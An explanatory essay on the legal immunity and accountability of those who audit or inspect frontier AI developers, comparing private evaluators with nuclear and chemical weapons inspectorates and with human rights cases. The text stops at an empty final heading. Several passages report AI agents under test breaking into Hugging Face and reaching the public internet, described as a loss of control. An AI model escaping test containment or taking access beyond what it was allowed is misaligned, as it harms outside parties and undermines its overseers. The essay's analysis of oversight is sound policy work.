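# Legal Immunity and Accountability of Those Who Audit or Regulate AI Developers

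## Who assesses AI developers, and what legal claims the work can provoke

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now let some outsiders test unreleased models, read internal safety documents, question staff and investigate incidents. An assessor is anyone outside a developer who tests, audits or inspects it, whether a charity, a government or the developer itself funds the work.

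Assessing AI developers can harm people. Assessors hold secrets that rivals would want, their findings can damage a company's reputation, and some of their tests involve AI agents that try to break into computers. When something goes wrong, the injured party may want to sue and a prosecutor may want to bring charges. The law of the host state, meaning the state where the assessor works, must then determine whether a court can hear the case and who pays. Lawmakers settled these questions long ago, in quite different ways, for diplomats, weapons inspectors, bank supervisors and financial auditors, but they are only starting to do so for those who assess AI developers.

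Assessors who could be ruined by a lawsuit may soften their findings about a company with far better lawyers. But full immunity from lawsuits gives them less reason to be careful, and anyone who is hurt may have to bear the loss alone.

### Four kinds of assessor

The best-known assessors are private evaluators who work under contract. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, most of them done in partnership with the developer. METR takes no payment for this work, though the companies provide access and free use of their models. Irregular, a security firm, tests how well OpenAI's models can hack.

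A newer kind of auditor has a legal status under state law. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One covers standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state has designated as expert, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Illinois has its own audit law.

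Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so, as does CAISSI (formerly CAISI), a centre in the US Commerce Department whose independence some observers doubt. The European Union's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. Public and private work overlaps in practice, as METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the AI Office.

International inspectorates, the remaining kind, exist only as proposals, most of which borrow from nuclear or chemical weapons inspection.

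Experts disagree about whether public bodies or private firms should assess AI developers. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, security audits and tests from the outside largely to private firms under public oversight. They argue that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a motive to be lenient so that it will be chosen again. The policy writer Anton Leicht would instead have private evaluators examine the companies and leave every decision to the government. He thinks the US government lacks the talent to do the evaluations itself, and that officials stationed inside private companies would be too intrusive. Neither case is conclusive.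 Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how regimes divide the work and do not measure how well the regimes perform, and Leicht concedes that his evaluators might grow too close to the companies they assess.

An assessor's legal position depends heavily on what gives them the right of access. A METR employee working at a developer's office in San Francisco has a contract, and so has roughly the legal standing of any visiting consultant. A British civil servant doing the same test on the same model there works for a foreign state and may have a defence that the METR employee lacks. An international inspector would rely on a treaty.

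### How assessors get in

Private assessors get access because the developer agrees to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and under which the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

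In September 2026 two developers promised evaluators greater access. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of the others. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

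Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the banking comparison, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at the companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The last objection is the strongest, and it is a legal one. A bank supervisor's authority comes from statute, so the bank cannot remove the supervisor.

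Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

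METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that its evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

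OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce takes no payment, that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may request redactions, and that Transluce may publish nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally. Unresolved disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

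Critics agree with Transluce on that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none covers the main task in the original pledge, checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

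On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate, voluntary commitment that is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. They agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that reads the audit reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports his remark, along with doubts about how strict and clear the controls are.

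On 3 December, the companies that signed the Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both present their embedded evaluators as part of their response to the Accord, but it is doubtful that a six-week study of one set of tests amounts to an audit of a company's controls.

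Very little of this settles who pays when an assessor causes harm. Transluce's announcement is unusually frank about access, money, staff approval, disputes and redactions, but it doesn't mention liability. The contract behind it may well cover liability, but an outsider whose computers were damaged by a test could not tell from the announcement.

### What each legal protection does

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, or exposure to punishment for an offence. Lawmakers and contracting parties can change its effects in several ways, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim.

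Suppose an assessor tests a model carelessly and clears it. A small clinic buys the model, which deletes the clinic's patient records. The clinic loses $1 million and sues both the assessor and the developer. For simplicity, assume that a court would order each to pay half if no special rule applied.

Immunity from suit stops the court from hearing the case against the assessor, whatever its merits, so the judge never considers whether the test was careless. Functional immunity covers only what its holder does in an official capacity, which would include the test. Personal immunity covers everything its holder does while in post, including in private life. The body that holds an immunity can waive it (give it up) in a particular case.

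Good-faith protection, which applies later in the process, is a statutory rule that an official or auditor is not liable unless the act was in bad faith. The court can hear the clinic's case and look at the evidence, but the clinic cannot win by proving only carelessness. An indemnity does not affect the clinic's rights. It is a promise by someone else, perhaps an employer, an insurer or the developer, to pay whatever the court orders the assessor to pay.

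A developer safe harbour is legal protection that a developer gains by passing an audit or obtaining a certificate. An evaluator safe harbour is legal protection for an outsider who tests an AI system in good faith. It is usually meant to stop the developer, or a prosecutor, from treating the test itself as a breach of contract or a computer crime, so it would normally not affect the clinic's claim.

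| Rule in force | Clinic against assessor | Clinic against developer | Clinic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Wins $500,000 | Wins $500,000 | $1 million |
| Immunity from suit, no waiver | Court cannot hear the case | Wins $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Good-faith protection | Loses, unless it proves bad faith | Wins $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Indemnity for the assessor | Wins $500,000, which someone else pays | Wins $500,000 | $1 million |
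| Developer safe harbour | Wins $500,000 | Loses | $500,000 |
| Evaluator safe harbour of the usual kind | Wins $500,000 | Wins $500,000 | $1 million |

In debates about AI audits, "safe harbour" can mean protection for the developer or for the assessor, and people often don't say which. If the developer is protected, a clinic harmed by its AI system can't sue it, and the assessor is more exposed as the only party left worth suing. A safe harbour for assessors protects only them, so someone can consistently support one kind and oppose the other. A legislature that wanted to encourage audits might be tempted to give the developer a safe harbour and the assessor an immunity, but the clinic would then recover nothing from either. Brundage and colleagues seem to have this danger in mind when they recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing that avoid "a liability gap" and apply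 only to auditors who follow established good practice.

### Accountability is wider than liability

Lawsuits are only one way to make an assessor answer for bad work. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability more broadly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, an evaluator that publishes its methods but answers to nobody who can question them is transparent but not accountable.

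An assessor may have to answer to several institutions and to the public. A court can compel testimony and award money, but it acts slowly and only when someone with a legal claim brings a case. An employer can discipline or dismiss the assessor immediately. A licensing body can take away the right to practise. California's registry is a small step towards such a body, and Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. A legislature can summon witnesses and, if the assessor is a government body, cut its budget. The public can withdraw its trust, but it can judge only what is published, and in METR's study of Anthropic the redactions covered the most informative evidence.

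Immunity from suit prevents accountability through the courts but not through other channels. An inspector who has immunity but whose employer investigates complaints and fires people may well be more accountable than a private evaluator who has no immunity but is never sued.

In practice, private evaluators also answer to the developer. It can demand explanations and shut them out, which is probably the consequence they fear most. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on the state's audit laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This relationship fits Bovens's definition quite well, but it is a problem that the forum is also the party under assessment.

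### Five acts and who would bring the case

How much a protection matters depends on what the assessor has done. The five acts below, ordered from routine to alarming, set the assessor against different opponents. Each example assumes a private assessor with no special protection who works on site at a developer in San Francisco.

1. The assessor injures a cyclist while driving to work. The cyclist would sue the assessor for negligence in a California court, and a car insurer would normally pay. California courts do not usually hold an employer responsible for an ordinary commute. If the assessor had been drinking, the San Francisco district attorney could prosecute. Nothing here has to do with AI, which is the use of the example: functional immunity would probably not reach the drive to work, whereas personal immunity would.

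2. The assessor carelessly leaks a trade secret. The developer would sue for breach of the non-disclosure agreement and perhaps under trade-secret law as well. A prosecutor would have little to work with, because the federal crime of trade-secret theft requires intent. Evaluators take the risk seriously. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. The developer's own staff run risks of their own when they share information with outsiders. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, and thezvi expects this to make others more cautious.

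3. The assessor publishes a damaging finding that is wrong. Here too the developer is the likely plaintiff, this time for defamation or for false statements about its product. Investors who sold their shares in a panic might try as well, with a weaker case. No prosecutor has any business with an honest mistake. Such mistakes are quite possible without any carelessness: much of the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained unsure how to read it.

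4. The assessor takes a bribe to clear a model. The developer paid the bribe and will hardly complain, so the case needs a prosecutor. For a private evaluator that would probably be the district attorney, under California's law against commercial bribery. Federal prosecutors would take over if the assessor were a US official. The evaluator's employer could dismiss and sue its corrupt employee, and people whom the model later harmed could sue both the assessor and the developer, provided that they ever learned of the payment. Money would stand out at an organisation like METR, which accepts none from developers for its assessments. With an auditor who charges the developer a fee, a bribe could hide inside the fee.

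5. The assessor runs a test that escapes and damages an outsider's computers. The outsider would sue the assessor, the assessor's employer and the developer, and would leave them to argue about whose fault it was. If the computers stood in another country, the case might begin there. A criminal charge is harder to bring, since American computer-crime law looks for knowing or intentional conduct and here the software picked the target. This act is no longer hypothetical in its essentials. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations by AISI, which had switched internet access on deliberately, and by Irregular, which had meant its tests to stay isolated. Public authorities may sue as well. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit against OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his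 claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

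## Immunity for international inspectors

The assessor in those five examples had no special protection, but a treaty would stop the host state's courts from hearing most claims against an inspector from an international body. The two existing bodies that AI proposals usually copy are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants, many of them private.

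### Why international officials have immunity

An international body has no territory of its own, so its staff always work under the jurisdiction of some member state's courts. If those courts could fine or jail staff for what they reported, one state would control a body that belongs to all its members. The standard remedy is functional immunity, which protects officials from legal action over their official work. It does not cover private matters such as rent or divorce, because ruling on those gives a court no control over the organisation's work.

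Personal immunity needs a further justification, usually that a government unable to prosecute an inspector over a report might look for a pretext in the inspector's private life, such as a bar fight or a mistake on a customs form.

Inviolability restrains the police rather than the courts. Nobody may arrest or detain the protected person, or seize their papers. An inspector with functional immunity and inviolability could lose a lawsuit over unpaid rent, but the police could not detain them on the way to a plant. The inspector's papers are also protected in lawsuits between other people, so a clinic suing an AI developer over a faulty model could not make an international inspector hand over notes on the tests.

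The *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (United Nations, 1946) set the pattern. Section 18 gives ordinary officials functional immunity. Section 19 gives the Secretary-General and the assistant secretaries-general diplomatic immunity, which is personal and extends to their spouses and minor children. Section 22 gives outside experts on UN missions inviolability during the mission and functional immunity that continues after it ends. National delegates have no immunity from their own country's authorities, but the Convention makes no such exception for officials or experts. An American inspector working in San Francisco under the same rules would therefore be immune in American courts.

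The immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so under sections 20 and 23 the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive it when, in his opinion, the immunity "would impede the course of justice" and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Secretary-General judges both conditions himself, which weakens the duty. Section 21 adds a general duty to cooperate with local authorities and prevent abuse. If the immunity is not waived, section 29 requires the UN to offer another way to settle the dispute.

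### How the immunity stops a lawsuit

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999). It concerned Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist who reported to the UN on the independence of judges and lawyers. Companies sued him for defamation in the Malaysian courts over a magazine interview he gave about litigation in Malaysia. Such a case should go through the following steps, two of which Malaysia failed to carry out.

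1. The Secretary-General decides whether the expert was acting on the UN's mission, and whether to waive the immunity. He found that Cumaraswamy had given the interview as rapporteur, and did not waive.
2. The host government passes this finding to the court. Malaysia's government failed to do so.
3. The court rules on immunity before it considers whether the claim has any merit. The Malaysian courts let the case go on instead.
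4. If the state and the UN still disagree, a UN body asks the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Section 30 of the Convention obliges both sides to accept the opinion as decisive.

The International Court of Justice held, by fourteen votes to one, that section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy and that he was immune for what he said in the interview. It also found that Malaysia's government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding, that the courts should have dealt with immunity at the outset, and that a national court may set such a finding aside only for the most compelling reasons.

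Cumaraswamy won, but only after more than two years of litigation. Immunity from suit ends a case early if the host government cooperates; otherwise the expert has to keep defending himself while the institutions argue. The plaintiffs were private companies, as they probably would be in a dispute over an AI inspection, and they sued over remarks to a journalist rather than a formal report. An inspector who criticised a developer in an interview may not deserve the same protection as one who did so in a report. Under the 1999 opinion, though, the inspector's own organisation would largely decide whether immunity applied.

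The immunity must also exist in the law that local courts apply. British courts, for example, do not apply a treaty until it is part of domestic law. A British order puts the immunity into domestic law for nuclear inspectors who are not on the IAEA's staff. Its *Part V Experts* makes them immune from suit for things "done or omitted to be done" in their official functions, unless the IAEA waives the immunity. The protection for omissions would matter to an AI inspector who overlooked a danger.

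### Nuclear inspectors

The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) largely follows the UN pattern. Staff inspectors have functional immunity at all times. During an inspection and while travelling to and from it, they also have inviolability as far as their work requires. The agency has the same right and duty to waive immunity as the UN Secretary-General does.

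A host state has more remedies under this agreement than under the UN Convention. If it suspects an abuse of immunity, it first consults the agency. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the International Court of Justice. If the court finds an abuse, the state may withhold that immunity, provided that the agency can still do its main work. The state may not expel officials for anything they do in an official capacity, but it may expel most of them for abuses outside their duties if the foreign minister approves the order after consulting the agency's Director General.

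Host states also have a say in who inspects them. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the template for the agency's inspection agreements with states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this template, the Director General proposes each inspector by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state may also object later, and the agency must then propose someone else. The matter goes to the agency's board only if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. States that never accepted the 1959 agreement must still grant immunities that let the inspectors work effectively.

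This right of refusal partly substitutes for a lawsuit, because a state can keep out an inspector it considers careless or suspects of spying. But the template does not require the state to give a reason, so it can just as easily refuse an inspector for being too thorough.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer precedent for AI than nuclear inspections. Chemical inspectors enter private plants, where a process may be very valuable to a competitor, as a training method would be at an AI company. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention gave its inspectors stronger immunity than IAEA inspectors have, and added rules on secrecy.

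The Chemical Weapons Convention grants inspectors immunity in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the treaty's annexes are as binding as its main articles. From arrival in the country until departure, inspectors have the same inviolability and immunity from the courts as diplomats. Diplomats are immune from all criminal charges and from all civil suits except a few kinds concerning private land, inheritance or outside business. The inspectors' immunity is therefore close to personal during the visit. Their papers, samples and approved equipment are also inviolable. After they leave, they keep only functional immunity.

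The annex obliges inspectors to respect the host's laws and observe the plant's safety rules, even though the local courts cannot enforce those laws against them. If the host believes they have abused their immunity, it consults the OPCW's Director-General, but the annex does not entitle it to withhold immunity afterwards. The Director-General "may" waive immunity on conditions much like the UN's. The Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker here than the UN and IAEA texts, which require a waiver when those conditions hold.

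A state can reject an inspector when the OPCW proposes the name, and can object later with 30 days' notice. But once it knows that an inspection is coming, it may not remove anyone from the team. A state that accuses another of cheating may send an observer with the team, though the host can turn the observer away. Observers have nearly the same protection as inspectors, so an official of a rival government can attend with a diplomat's immunity.

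The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is meant to prevent leaks. Inspectors may request only the information they need, may not record unrelated information they come across, and may include only facts relevant to compliance in their reports. The host can point out equipment or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the treaty's ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date.

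If a secret leaks, the main response is disciplinary. Under the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2019), the Director-General must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach. Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, whatever the intention. In the meantime, he can restrict suspects' access to information, stop their pay or suspend them. He weighs intent, damage and private gain in his report, and the state that complained receives the full version. Serving staff face discipline under the staff rules, and former staff can lose financial entitlements or the chance of being rehired.

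A waiver of immunity is considered only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and the investigation has established individual responsibility. The staff member may be able to appeal. Even after a waiver, a state must have a law that covers the leak and choose to use it. The OPCW policy urges member states to make this possible, but lets them decide whether their courts have jurisdiction.

The company that lost its secret has only a small role in this process. Its complaint alone does not oblige the Director-General to investigate, so it needs its government to complain as well, and it joins the consultations only if the government nominates it. The OPCW annex excludes any liability of the organisation for leaks by its staff, so a firm could recover nothing from the OPCW even if the OPCW dismissed an inspector whose carelessness had given the firm's process to a competitor. A dispute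 between a state and the OPCW over a breach goes to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 members, four from each of five world regions, which tries to mediate. If mediation fails, the commission can only make recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only when the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to accept one.

*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015), an article on the OPCW's legal position, reports almost no legal conflicts over its immunities. That is mildly reassuring, but the immunities may have deterred lawsuits, or few people may have wanted to sue, and we can't tell which from the lack of conflicts. There may also have been leaks that nobody traced.

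Frontier AI developers would probably find these terms harder to accept than chemical firms have. Patents protect many chemical processes even after a competitor learns the details, whereas AI developers rely heavily on secrecy and on being a few months ahead. Damage would also be hard to prove. If a rival's models improved after a leak, the cause might be the leak, an engineer who had changed jobs, or the rival's own research.

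### The argument for immunity, applied to AI

The argument for giving inspectors immunity has three premises:

1. Findings will sometimes anger the host government or the inspected company.
2. The government or the company could use the host's courts to punish the inspector.
3. Weaker protection, such as good-faith protection or an indemnity, would not keep the inspector independent.

If all three are true, inspectors need functional immunity. Personal immunity also requires that pretexts be a real danger.

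If an inspector reported that a developer had exceeded an agreed limit on training, the company might have to halt its most expensive project, and its managers would be angry even if the courts were independent. Anger over findings would be more concentrated than in chemical inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, so a quarrel with one host seldom threatens the whole system. Nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would depend on the goodwill of the two governments that its findings hurt most.

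Whether a host country could use its courts to punish an inspector depends on how independent they are. Independent judges will not convict an inspector because a minister wants them to, but a prosecutor can still bring charges and a company can still sue, as companies did in Malaysia. Even an inspector who wins may spend years fighting the case. In China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, a government determined to convict an inspector would face few obstacles.

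Rivalry between the two host states could also protect inspectors. If each state had its own people inside the other's companies, an arrest by one would provoke an arrest by the other. This risk might deter both governments while they wanted inspections to continue, but the first arrest could well end the inspections.

The claim that weaker protection would not suffice is the most doubtful of the three, at least where judges are independent. Good-faith protection defeats most claims over honest mistakes, an indemnity pays for the rest, and courts can dismiss hopeless cases early. These protections are worth little in a hostile court, because its judges would decide whether the inspector had acted in good faith, and an indemnity cannot keep the inspector out of prison.

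China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that gave inspectors full immunity in China but weaker immunity in the United States, because that would treat its judges as less trustworthy than American ones. The two states would probably have to accept equal terms, so the United States would have to give Chinese inspectors whatever immunity it wanted for its own inspectors in China. I think this reciprocity is the best reason for strong immunity in a deal between the two, and it doesn't depend on any fault in American courts.

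The same immunity would protect an inspector who was spying. That risk is greater when the inspectors come from a rival state, but it exists even when they work for an international body. In the 1990s, for example, the United States used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### What AI proposals leave open

One draft treaty, published online alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled partly on the OPCW and the IAEA. The draft's Article III describes the agency's structure in some detail but has no immunity clause. Perhaps the drafters meant to deal with immunity later, as the IAEA's founders did. The IAEA's statute left the matter to a separate agreement.

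Parts of the agency's structure would still affect immunity. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the United States and China, and could recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. If the Director-General decided whether to waive immunity, as at the OPCW, either government would need the support of most of the council to remove a Director-General who refused.

Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It* assigns model testing to the agency's own officials. A note quotes the IAEA's rule that staff must not disclose industrial secrets. But the Director-General may share detailed information with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Publishing a secret under that power would be authorised, so the developer could not claim a breach and would receive compensation only if the treaty separately provided for it.

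The other proposal, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), involves no international body. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and logs. The proposal does not discuss what would happen if somebody sued or arrested an inspector. It argues that inspections would change little for trade secrets, which already leak through staff turnover, publications and spying.

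Even if that is right, inspectors could still break American law by doing their job. The law makes it a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign government without authorisation, and a Chinese inspector who reported to Beijing on an American company's code could be doing that. Immunity would prevent prosecution, but it wouldn't define what inspectors may report. An agreement would have to do that first.

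AI Frontiers cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for decades. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had the inviolability and immunity of diplomats while in the other country, and the state that sent them decided whether to waive that immunity. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept the diplomatic model. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar wording, but an international official decides on waivers. Whole-lab inspection would have no such official, so if a Chinese inspector leaked an American company's secret, the Chinese government would presumably decide whether an American court could hear the case.

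Arms inspectors also learned fewer secrets worth stealing. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah, but their job was to check what left the plant, not to read the engineers' messages. An inspector who reads an AI developer's code may learn enough to help a competitor copy it, so granting the same diplomatic immunity would be considerably riskier for the host. A joint commission or a neutral official could take over decisions about waiving immunity, but the two governments would then have to build part of the international body that this plan avoids.

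### The five acts under treaty rules

Suppose an AI treaty copied either the IAEA's rules or the OPCW's, and an international inspector in San Francisco committed each of the five acts. The table covers the case where the organisation does not waive immunity.

| Act | Under IAEA rules | Under OPCW rules |
|---|---|---|
| Injures a cyclist on the way to work | Immune only if the drive counts as an official act; no arrest on the journey | Immune from suit and prosecution until departure; afterwards only if the drive was an official act |
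| Carelessly leaks a trade secret | Immune if the leak happened in the course of official work | Immune until departure; afterwards on the same condition |
| Publishes a damaging finding that is wrong | Immune permanently | Immune permanently |
| Takes a bribe to clear a model | Probably not immune, but no arrest during the inspection | Immune until departure; afterwards probably not |
| Runs a test that escapes | Immune if the test was part of the mission | Immune until departure; afterwards on the same condition |

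The injured cyclist is much worse off under the OPCW's rules. The district attorney could not charge a drunk inspector until the inspector had left the country, and would then have to get them back. Waiving immunity ought to be easy in such a case, since a trial over drunk driving would hardly threaten the organisation's independence. The IAEA's rules would probably require a waiver.

Immunity is most useful when an inspector makes a mistaken finding, because the developer has a motive to sue and the inspector may have done nothing worse than misread ambiguous evidence. Immunity is harder to defend when an inspector leaks information, because the developer would have to persuade the US government to complain and then hope that the inspector's employer took the complaint seriously.

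Taking a bribe is not part of an inspector's functions, so functional immunity should not cover it. However, a favourable report given in return is an official act, and the inspector's papers are inviolable. A prosecutor might therefore be able to prove the payment but have trouble proving what the developer got for it.

The chemical and nuclear regimes largely avoid cases like the escaped test. Both the IAEA template and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid inspectors to operate a facility. Inspectors who want to see a process run must ask the plant's staff to run it, so the operator would usually be responsible for an accident. An AI treaty could copy this rule and have the developer's staff run every test at the inspectors' request. An outsider whose computers were damaged could then sue the developer. Whole-lab inspection would come close to this, because its inspectors could read the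 company's systems but not run anything on them. The International Superintelligence Agency's officials, however, would run tests themselves. If the agency had the IAEA's immunities, an outsider harmed by a test could sue neither the official nor the agency unless the agency waived immunity.

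## Recourse for people harmed by an immune body

The main objection to immunity is that it can leave an innocent person with no court to hear their claim. A hospital whose computers crash because an inspector's test escaped did not sign the treaty or choose the inspector, and it benefits from the inspection no more than anyone else does. If no court can hear its claim, it has to pay for damage caused by a scheme meant to benefit everyone.

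Defenders of immunity usually reply, as the International Court of Justice did in the Malaysian defamation case, that whether a court can hear a case is separate from whether the victim should receive compensation. The UN may well owe money for what its agents do, but claimants must get it through a procedure that the UN provides. This reply depends on those procedures working, and their record is poor, especially where the harm was greatest.

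### When European law requires an alternative

*Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, is the best-known attempt to make immunity depend on whether people have another way to seek a remedy. The court hears complaints that a European state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which includes a right of access to a court.

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked at a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Darmstadt, Germany, from 1977 to 1990, through a series of companies that supplied their services to ESA. They argued that a German law on temporary staff had made them ESA employees. German labour courts at three levels refused to hear the claim because ESA was immune. ESA's governing council declined to waive immunity, although it had much the same duty to do so as the UN Secretary-General has.

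The judges in Strasbourg unanimously found no violation. They accepted the usual case for immunity, but said "a material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They decided that the men could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board or sued the companies that had hired them out.

The judges applied the test leniently, since it was enough for them that the routes were open in principle. The Appeals Board heard disputes with staff, and ESA had never accepted that the two men were staff, so the board would first have had to decide whether it could hear their case. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier reached the same result by only seventeen votes to fifteen.

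Some national courts have been stricter. In 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld a ruling that let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. An organisation that wants to keep its immunity in such a court has a good reason to set up an independent tribunal.

The European Court of Human Rights then had to apply the test to a much harder case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims around Srebrenica, a town that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area and that a small, lightly armed Dutch battalion was supposed to protect. Relatives of the dead sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune. The relatives then complained to the European Court that they had nowhere else to bring their claim against the UN.

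In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint even though it agreed that neither Dutch law nor the UN offered an alternative means of redress. The judges held that the lack of an alternative does not by itself make immunity unlawful. The peacekeepers were acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council take binding measures to keep the peace, and the judges did not want national courts to interfere with that work. They added that the seriousness of the wrong, even genocide, does not override immunity in a civil case, and that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide a procedure.

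The relatives could still sue the Netherlands, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held it partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch soldiers had sent out of their compound. The court set the state's share at 10 per cent of the damages because it thought the men would probably have died anyway.

Recourse against an AI inspectorate would depend heavily on how states created it. If they used an ordinary treaty, as with ESA, a developer in London could argue that British courts should respect the inspectorate's immunity only if it offered another way to settle claims. If the Security Council created the inspectorate under Chapter VII, as it did the one that searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s, the Srebrenica decision suggests that the developer would lose. Neither ruling binds the United States or China, where most of the inspections would take place.

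### Cholera in Haiti

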